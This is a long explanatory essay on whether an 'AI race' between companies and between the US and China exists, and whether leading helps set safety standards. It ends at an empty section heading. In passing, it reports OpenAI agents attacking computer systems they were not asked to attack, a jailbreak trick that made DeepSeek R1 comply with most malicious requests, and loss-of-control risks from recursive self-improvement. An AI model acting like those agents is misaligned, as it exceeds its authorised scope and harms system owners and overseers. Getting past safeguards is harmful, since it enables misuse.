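# The "AI race" and whether competing to set ethics standards makes AI safer

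## What people mean by an AI race

An AI race is a competition between companies or between states that believe getting advanced AI before their rivals will bring a large reward. Most writers on the subject use "advanced AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. The companies competing are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

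The choice of word affects how people view safety testing. Someone who thinks being ahead decides everything will see a month of testing as a month lost to a rival, while someone who sees AI as an ordinary market may see it as a normal part of making a product.

### Two contests under one name

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes a race for AI supremacy "between labs, companies and countries". People often treat these as a single race, but companies and countries want different things from AI, and a claim that is true of one race may be false of another.

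Companies compete for customers, staff and investment. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) listed their goals as AGI, AI that can improve itself, talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. Some of this competition is over price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months in the first part of 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by August the competition for customers had spread beyond OpenAI and Anthropic to these cheaper models.

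States compete for power in the belief that the first country to develop AGI could attain global dominance, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The usual reasoning is that if AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A short lead could then grow into a very long one, and the country ahead could turn its economic and technological superiority into military superiority. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who disputes the last step. He argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

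American politicians have eagerly adopted the language of racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Kamphuis and Leijnen note in *Here's what you need to know about the new AI 'arms race'* that China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That is a broader aim than reaching superintelligence first, however, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to do the latter.

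How close the United States and China are depends on the measure. Epoch AI found, on data running to about the end of 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed "almost completely". In September 2026 Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Computing power is much less evenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The two countries' industries are also structured differently.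 Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

The race between countries and the race between companies are connected. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI has opposed some proposed rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt America's prospects against China. That argument uses competition between countries to support a policy that suits the company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger criticism from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. If he is right, the Chinese government's intentions do little to explain why a US company is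 hurrying.

### What makes a contest a race

A running race has a finish line, a ranking, and a prize that depends on the ranking. Ordinary market competition has these only loosely, if at all. Two bakeries on one street can compete for years, and the one that opened second can still be profitable.

Writers on AI disagree about how many of these features a contest needs to count as a race. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, define a technological race as a contest over a new technology in which whoever gets there first earns the most. Their definition doesn't require a finish line, so it allows for a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, by contrast, argue that a race must have a clearly defined goal state, which is why nobody speaks of a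 GDP race. The only goal state they can find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. By this definition, even fierce competition for customers isn't a race.

Economists have closely studied patent races. The economics blog IPdigIT (2014) describes these as races in which two or more firms pursue the same invention, and each chooses how much to spend on research in the hope of filing first. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) opens with the most famous case. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876. Bell got the patent, and Gray is now little known.

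An example with invented figures shows how such a prize changes behaviour. Suppose that a patent is worth $100 million, and that each of two firms has a chance of winning equal to its share of their combined spending. If each spends $10 million, each has an even chance and an expected gain of $40 million. A firm that doubles its spending raises its chance to two in three and its expected gain to about $47 million. Its rival then does better by doubling too, which returns both to an even chance but cuts each firm's expected gain to $30 million. The public may benefit by getting the invention sooner, but in the early economic models that Thompson and Kuhn review, racing firms spend more on research than is best for society.

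Real patent races are less tidy than this because nobody announces the winner. The American patent office keeps an application secret for at least 18 months, usually counted from the day of filing, so a firm can keep competing without knowing it has lost. The office then typically takes about three years from filing to decide what rights the winner gets. Thompson and Kuhn used the resulting overlaps to find races, looking for pairs of applications that claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. They estimate that 10 to 11% of patents come out of a race. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related research afterwards. They detected no effect on a firm's profits from winning a single race, which they attribute to large firms winning and losing so many races that the results roughly cancel out.

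AI differs from a patent race because no patent office shuts the second developer of a powerful model out of the market, so the reward for being first has to come from somewhere else. Askell and colleagues suggest that the first company may, for example, keep its methods secret, tie customers to its product, or take scarce chips, data and researchers before others can. They also acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that the reward for being first in AI may turn out to be weak. The finding about large firms matters here too, because a company can bear to lose one race if every new model is a small race of its own, but it gets no second try if there is a single prize at the end, as in the story of the intelligence explosion.

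### Races to the bottom and to the top

The two firms in the patent example have a collective action problem because each acts in its own interest and both end up worse off than they could have been. Such problems can still benefit everyone else. Askell and colleagues contrast a price war, which hurts sellers but pleases their customers, with pollution, which harms the public. Danger from AI could work like pollution. A hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others, and which the developer therefore doesn't take into account.

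In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because the others do or might. Askell and colleagues describe how one could start in AI. A company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals can then expect to rank lower, and they cut their own safety spending to catch up.

In a race to the top, competitors instead raise their standards because doing so wins customers, staff, trust or influence over rules. For instance, if buyers prefer the safer product, rivals have to match it. This works only if buyers know which product is safer, and Askell and colleagues expect that buyers often can't tell with complex AI models.

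Competitors might also slow down together. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In August 2026 Siegler compared the mood among the leading companies to a yellow flag in Formula One, when every driver must slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Siegler conceded that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. A yellow flag is a common rule, meaning a standard or speed limit that binds every competitor at once, so a driver who slows down for it doesn't fall behind the others.

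### Ethics standards and who writes them

"Ethics standards" is a loose name for rules on how people should build and use AI. Some are much more binding than others. The least binding are principles, which are short statements of aims such as fairness, transparency or human oversight. Companies, professional associations and intergovernmental bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development write them. Principles are rarely specific enough to guide an engineer's daily work.

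A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger, for example if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it.

Technical standards specify methods, such as how to run a test or what records to keep. Expert committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization draft them, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Siegler mentions a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a new standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders have endorsed the plan.

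Laws made by legislatures and regulators can bind a developer that never agreed to them, but only within their jurisdiction. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move fairly easily, so countries might loosen their rules to attract them. But they also cite research in which competition between regulators led to more regulation.

Competing over ethics standards can mean different things. A company can decide on its own to publish a stricter framework than its rival's, but to shape a technical standard or a statute, it has to persuade other people while its rivals try to do the same.

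### The field in late 2026

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the field, and Google is close. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, and Google was nearer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A month later the two leaders' best public models were level again, at about 174 points, in a comparison by the analyst Michael Parekh (2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026), at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion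 a year earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*). Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and their commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and $750 billion. Each company has therefore promised its suppliers more than ten times what it now takes in a year, and it can hardly keep that promise without growing fast. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion over five years. Google and Amazon both sell AI of their own, but they also hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*).

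These companies compete, but it is disputed whether they or their governments are in a race. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, says there is no race to win. Two further questions are whether competition lowers safety practice, as several formal models predict, and whether it raises safety practice when developers compete over ethics standards as well as capabilities.

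## The view that there is no AI race

In January 2019, American executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos warned that China might be winning the AI race. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, responded the same week with the essay *There is no AI – race*. A lightly reworded version, *The Myth About the Race for Artificial Intelligence*, followed in March. Dignum considers talk of a race "both wrong and dangerous" because it makes people think about competition and leaves them gloomy.

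### Whether AI has a finish line

Dignum defines a race as a contest of speed against a clock or to a set point. AI development has no set point, and nobody has fixed a time for it to stop, so nobody can tell when or where anyone has won. Dignum adds that someone could win only if there were a moment after which people could stop developing technology. There may be "some battles to be won", but whoever wins one still has work to do.

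But a race can have a finish line even if the technology keeps improving afterwards. Bell won the race to patent the telephone in 1876, and engineers have been improving telephones ever since. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with Dignum that a race needs an end point, but they think a decisive lead over everyone else could be one. Whether anyone could get such a lead depends on what AI can become, not on the definition of "race".

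Dignum doubts that AI will ever reach the end points people propose for it. Her book *The AI Paradox* (Princeton University Press, February 2026) compares expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence to expecting airplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. The comparison appears in Ben Tarnoff's review, *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* (2026). In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, Dignum also said that the goal keeps changing. People once considered chess programs, spam filters and digital maps to be AI, but now think of them as ordinary software. The latest goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is hard to define.

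Max Scott, a former American diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, makes a similar point in *Beyond the Space Race*. Reaching orbit and landing on the Moon were clear milestones, whereas AGI may be "a gradual realization". Scott and Dignum may well be right that nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrives, but a country could still gain a decisive military lead from an AI system without anyone agreeing on whether it is AGI.

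A contest can also reward being ahead even if it never ends, as when professional tennis players compete all year for their world ranking. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race of this kind in AI, and the competition between the best models looks rather like one. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports figures from Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers and models are rated with Elo, a scoring system from chess. In 2023, 97 points separated the first model from the fourth, and the gap has since fallen below 25. By the standard Elo formula, the top model would have beaten the fourth in about 64% of votes in 2023, and would now win about 54% at most. The IAPP thinks that close results increase the pressure to compete. Such results also suggest that being first is often temporary, which fits Dignum's view better than the idea of a permanent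 winner.

The Austrian institute oiip, which studies international affairs, says the answer depends on the country. It calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, which is disputable for the reasons Fearon gives about nuclear deterrence. It judges that no other state can realistically secure independent access to every layer of the technology, so the rest can only choose how to manage their dependence. If so, Europe would lose little by following Dignum's advice not to run, because it couldn't win anyway.

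### The bet against deep learning

Dignum also argued in 2019 that if there is a race, it is the wrong one to run. The United States and China were betting on deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from huge amounts of data. Dignum thought deep learning had achieved remarkable results, such as recognising faces and finding cancer cells in scans. But recognising patterns is only one part of intelligence. People can also reason and make decisions with little or contradictory information, and Dignum thought this would need other methods. Dignum cited a study of 25 years of AI research that concluded the era of deep learning was coming to an end. Europe was strong in social robotics and in symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules, so Dignum thought it would be a mistake for Europe to copy the United States and China.

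That forecast was wrong. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use deep learning, and a European government that had moved its research money to symbolic AI in 2019 would have missed the method behind them. Tarnoff, who admires much of the book, thinks large language models have cast doubt on some of its claims about what machines can't do. Dignum acknowledged in the Carnegie interview that data-driven models now dominate. She still defends the alternatives, but now on the grounds that they are more transparent and easier to regulate, which can be true however well deep learning works.

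Dignum's essay also objected that people find deep learning's results hard to understand, and that "there is no business model for untrustworthy AI". The first objection still applies. Tarnoff notes that even the creators of a language model can't say precisely why it gave a particular response. Customers buy such models anyway, as Anthropic's revenue shows, but investors may not get their money back. In the interview, Dignum called the spending "a huge gamble", which seems fair because the two leading companies' commitments to buy computing power far exceed their revenue.

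Dignum also objected to AI's energy use, which the essay put at about that of a small city. This objection gets stronger as deep learning succeeds, because serving more customers requires more data centres.

### A race that people chose

By 2026 Dignum was arguing mainly against the idea that AI's course is inevitable. A post introducing the book, *The AI Paradox: Why the future of AI is ours to choose* (2026), doesn't mention a race. It describes AI as systems that people create, deploy and govern, and concludes that its future is "a matter of choice". The older theme still appears in the lecture slides *Responsible AI* (Dignum, 2026), which include the line "Innovation is not a race" and advice against an arms-race narrative in regulation.

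In the Carnegie interview, published as *The Myth of AI Inevitability*, Dignum argues that because people build AI, they can build it differently or decide not to build it. She says policymakers treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change. At present a very small group makes most of the decisions about AI, and the belief that AI is inevitable discourages everyone else from trying to change them.

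In the same interview, however, Dignum says that international organisations are falling behind in "the violence of this race". She also calls the need to be first "another narrative", and says it is so familiar that people can no longer get out of the "rat race".

These remarks contradict the claim that "there is no race" if it describes how companies and governments behave. They make more sense if the claim is meant as advice. On this reading, people are rushing, but nothing forces them to, and they would do better to stop. The 2019 essay was already partly advice, since it described race talk as dangerous as well as wrong and included recommendations for Europe in case the race was real.

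Dignum often says that "we" make the choices, but on her own account a few people make them, and they work for competing companies. The head of one company may be free to slow down and still expect a rival to take its customers. So each chooses to hurry. Telling them that the future is open doesn't solve this collective action problem, because someone has to get them to slow down together. Dignum does say in the interview that the most urgent questions need global answers from international agencies and organisations, but she also says the race is leaving these bodies behind.

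Tarnoff doubts the argument for another reason. According to the book, people control where AI goes because they build it. Engineers can open up a car or an airplane and see how it works, but they can't do this with a language model, and Tarnoff sees no guarantee that people will keep control of what they make.

### Whether everyone shares the outcome

Someone might also deny that there is a race because everyone shares the outcome of AI, so nobody can win at anyone else's expense. The 2019 essay doesn't argue this. It ends with the aim of ensuring the wellbeing of humankind and the environment, but leaves open who will actually benefit. Dignum comes closer to the argument in the Carnegie interview, where she says that people are rushing towards a point nobody understands, "probably some kind of cliff, and we will all fall down the cliff".

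Dignum describes shared harm, but she also hopes for shared benefits if people use AI to help them work together. She doesn't expect these benefits to come by themselves, and in her post she warns that AI will amplify existing inequalities without deliberate intervention. In the interview she criticises a Vatican document on AI for giving little attention to the people AI has already harmed and to the largely unseen workers who prepare its data.

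Scott argues that countries can share the benefits of AI. The internet and GPS both began as military projects, and Scott credits international collaboration with turning them into tools for everyone. AI needs collaboration too, because a system trained by and for Californians is unlikely to work as well in Cameroon. If the benefits spread like this, a country that comes second loses little. That might be reassuring about trade, but it is less so about defence, since the American armed forces had GPS first.

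An essay in TIME argues from shared harm instead. In a classic arms race, both sides spend money on weapons without gaining an advantage, but neither can stop alone without losing. In theory, one side could still pull ahead and win. With AI, the essay argues, the winner may be the advanced AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move. Dignum is sceptical that superintelligent machines are the most urgent threat. The danger she describes in her interview is a society that uses more and more AI to become ever more efficient without asking why. In either case, shared harm doesn't by itself stop a race, because each competitor may consider only its own share of the harm.

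### The harm in calling it a race

Some writers accept that there is competition but object to how people talk about it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, consider the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They worry that companies and governments will cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict will become more likely. They also say the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead. This position is easier to defend than Dignum's because it can still be right if the race turns out to be real.

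The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China wins AI companies government support and protects them from regulation, because anyone who asks for accountability appears to be harming the national interest. OpenAI, for example, has used competition with China to argue against copyright rules. Still, a company can benefit from a claim that is true, so these benefits are a reason to check whether the race is real but don't show that it isn't.

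In June 2026 the University of Cambridge published a collection of essays, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes the project's leader, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind. Harding agrees with Dignum that AI has no finish line, but argues that leaders who believe in one will refuse to slow down or to help others speed up, which makes the arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The economist Diane Coyle adds that the metaphor hurts middle-sized powers because it makes their interest in AI look like a matter of choosing a side.

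Harding's point about self-fulfilling prophecies counts against the view that there is no race. If enough leaders have acted on the belief that they are in a race, then they are in one, and the useful question is how to get out of it.

Harding suggests that policymakers think of the space race instead, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of rules. Scott mentions its best-known result, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which declared space the "province of all mankind". Critics object that the comparison suggests one country will win and the others will be left behind, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and puts high technology ahead of social problems. The comparison is also loose because, as Scott notes, the space race mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace, while people expect AI to affect every part of the economy.

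### National rankings

Governments often judge their position in the race by indexes that rank countries' "readiness" or "capacity" for AI. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Arthur Holland Michel (2023) found these indexes to be poor measures. The Oxford Insights index gave equal weight to ten indicators, so whether a country had an AI strategy counted as much as how many of its people used the internet. Seven of the ten came directly from other indexes. Stanford HAI and Tortoise Media both relied on data from LinkedIn, where people sometimes exaggerate their skills and which is more popular in some countries than in others. Some indexes may count a large, modern search service and a city council's decades-old software as one AI service each.

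Many states had nonetheless made it their policy to rise in the rankings. A government can improve its score on an index like the one from Oxford Insights by publishing a strategy, even if no one carries it out. Holland Michel would rather look at factors such as press freedom, the rule of law and economic equality, which may better indicate whether a country can use AI for the common good.

These faults don't show that there is no race, since a race can exist even if it is measured badly. They are also faults in measures of how ready a whole country is for AI, whereas claims that the United States leads China usually rest on tests of the two countries' best models. Those tests have problems of their own, but they don't depend on LinkedIn profiles.

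### Europe's advantage

Holland Michel also warns that race talk could turn ethics into a "stepping-stone to get ahead in the AI race", when it ought to be an end in itself. Dignum uses the same image approvingly, calling responsible development "THE stepping stone that will bring this powerful technology forward". Dignum also says that Europe has a strong ethical background, that Europeans may have an advantage in the alternatives to deep learning, and that only Europe can realise this vision at the moment.

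These claims about competition seem at odds with the essay's denial that there is a race. In her slides, Dignum also lists "competitive power" among the things that regulation can enhance, and says that responsible AI can help a business stand out. Tarnoff finds the same idea in the book, which argues that regulation helps innovation just as brakes allow cars to go faster.

Dignum may simply have been using language that European officials would listen to. In *AI first to purpose first*, a paper for Umeå University's AI Policy Lab, she and four co-authors also criticise the European Commission's "AI First" strategy for putting acceleration and competitiveness above democratic values and benefit to society.

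Dignum's position is more consistent if she objects to competing on speed and scale but not to Europe competing on trustworthiness. But then the 2019 title claims too much, because if customers prefer trustworthy AI and Europe is best placed to build it, there is still a contest, and she is telling Europe how to get ahead in it.

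## The view that the race is real and its leader sets the standards

Many American officials and technology executives believe that the AI race is real and that the leading country will shape how everyone else uses AI. They expect AI that can do AI research to turn a short lead into a lasting one. Because military strength is relative, they think no country can safely let a rival have such a lead. They also hope that if democracies lead, their values and safeguards will spread with the technology.

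The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. Like Dignum, the company rejects the idea that the race will end with one side winning for good. It expects a continuing contest over whether democracies or authoritarian governments write the rules.

### How a short lead could last

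In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is what would drive an intelligence explosion.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The leader takes six months to double its AI's abilities. Better AI speeds up the research, so the next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks. After ten and a half months, the leader's AI is eight times as capable as it was at the start, while the follower hasn't finished its first doubling. But if nothing interferes, the follower will reach the same point six months later. The lead lasts only if the leader uses those months to hold the follower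 back, or if the follower can't go as fast.

Anthropic expects China to be slower because it has much less computing power. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI will increasingly run the experiments itself. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the United States tightened its export controls, it could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

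Better algorithms are harder to keep from a rival than chips. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million were only "a few lines of code", and that spies might be getting hold of them. Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad explain why Chinese models are only months behind.

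In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that is supposed to make America's lead last. If such limits worked, that lead would depend mostly on America's chips.

### Why states care who is ahead

Two countries can both get richer from AI, but only one can have the stronger military. Amodei illustrates this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, by imagining AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on. A nation three years behind, he suggests, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

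Some American politicians worry about much smaller gaps. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were concerned about China eroding America's lead.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "lead" is too vague. One country might have the best model while another has more robots and factories, and a better test score doesn't give a country the capacity to build drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs to keep up, but asks which capability a country leads in, by how much, and whether the other side has a defence.

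Anthropic has a good argument that a short lead matters for cyberattacks. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Had a Chinese company built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same weaknesses before anyone repaired them. Even a lead of a few months would have mattered a great deal in that case. It is much less clear that such a lead would give the United States or China lasting military dominance.

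### What Washington and Beijing say

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, but later worried mainly that China would reach AGI first. In October 2022 the United States imposed broad export controls. The Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and its 2025 AI Action Plan also promotes exports of American AI.

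In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). President Trump said the same month that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

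On 20 November, however, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Chinese statements in autumn 2026 focused more on safety than on winning. Beijing's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may develop in a "self-accelerating" way (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could leave AI with aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said that no Chinese outlet of such authority had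 used stronger words about existential risk. But the essay didn't call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

China also disputes who should set the rules. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, says the Chinese position is that AI safety is "a global public good" that a few nations shouldn't monopolise. China's foreign ministry objected when Amodei called in September for curbs on Chinese AI, the Associated Press reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

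Public statements can't prove what a government is planning, and Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. Chinese companies are also interested in recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, a leading developer there, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Still, Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they don't see the level of secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States is racing consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

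### Whether leading sets the standards

Anthropic expects that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to write rules before China has comparable models. Other countries would buy American AI because it was the best and join the United States in setting norms. Amodei adds a more forceful method, in which democracies would share chips with countries that met their standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression, and deny chips to adversaries outside the group. This could work even if the best American model were only slightly ahead, because it depends on controlling the supply of chips.

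The paper offers no past case in which leading in AI spread safety standards abroad, and some of its evidence counts against the idea. American companies had led the field for years, yet Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests. When the American government's testing centre used a common trick for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. Chinese companies had stayed close behind American ones in capabilities without adopting their safety practices. Anthropic could reply that the lead was too short to have much influence, but its claim about standards would then be a prediction about a longer lead than anyone has yet had.

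Exports may matter more than being first. Anthropic says that Chinese surveillance technology has helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent, an example of a country spreading its practices without having the best AI models. In the scenario Anthropic fears for 2028, Chinese companies win much of the world market with second-rate models that are cheap and good enough. American policy can also limit American influence, because a foreign government can hardly adopt the safeguards in a model its people can't use. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

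Open-weight models further weaken the link between leading the race and setting the standards. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Because these models trail the best closed models by only about four months, a leading company soon can no longer decide who uses a new capability. Chinese developers present this openness as an advantage, partly because security teams can inspect and modify the models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

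Bessent wants the United States to compete by releasing more open models, as Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. That could win users for American technology, but those users could remove American safeguards just as easily. The leader would have more control if open models fell further behind. Anthropic thinks they might, because Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

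Safety methods can also spread between rivals without either one dominating. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think methods for controlling AI could spread the same way, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

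### The same argument in a rival's hands

If a Chinese lead would be a disaster for America, China may see an American lead as a disaster too. Rendall and colleagues argue that each side could therefore justify taking more risk. They quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

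The total risk grows when several countries reason this way. If two countries each took an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%. With five countries, it would be 41%. If the first country to succeed could stop the others, only its own risk would count. But every country could use that possibility to justify going first, and the least cautious one might well succeed first.

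The two sides' arguments are more alike than Amodei acknowledges. According to Bauschard, Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". Yet the same essay describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems that they hadn't been asked to attack, and says that less severe incidents happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. A Chinese official could cite those incidents to argue that the United States mustn't be allowed to lead.

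A growing lead could also provoke the country that is behind. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over AI, since both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Those reasons would be weaker if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

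### How much safety a lead can buy

People who want America to lead reply that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because neither side can stop to test its AI without falling behind. They argue that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication that covers China and technology, that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its AI safe, though he added that the plan might be futile.

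The plan doesn't require American companies to cut corners, because it widens the gap by slowing China down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor America could control in the contest. Amodei thinks tighter restrictions could widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. This is a better argument than simply calling for more speed, though China may still treat the restrictions as an attack. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who finds it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on safety while trying to hold the country back.

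The current lead wouldn't give much time for safety work. A quarter of a two-year lead is six months, but a quarter of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured is less than two months. In September Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work, but insisted that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. Under that limit, they can't gain even a year unless their lead grows a lot or China slows down too.

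Some safety measures may barely reduce America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates are asking for would slow America's progress by perhaps 1 to 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. If that is roughly right, even someone who badly wants America to win has little reason to oppose those rules.

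The country in front also has to choose to use its lead to make AI safer. In 2024 the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race ahead and use "a healthy lead" to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Amodei shares some of these worries and wants laws that would require safety tests and let the government block dangerous models.

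In early 2025 he doubted that the United States and China would ever slow down significantly, because so much economic and military power was at stake. But he thought they might reach a narrow agreement if strong evidence of danger appeared. By November 2026 the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

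## The view that competing over ethics standards is useful

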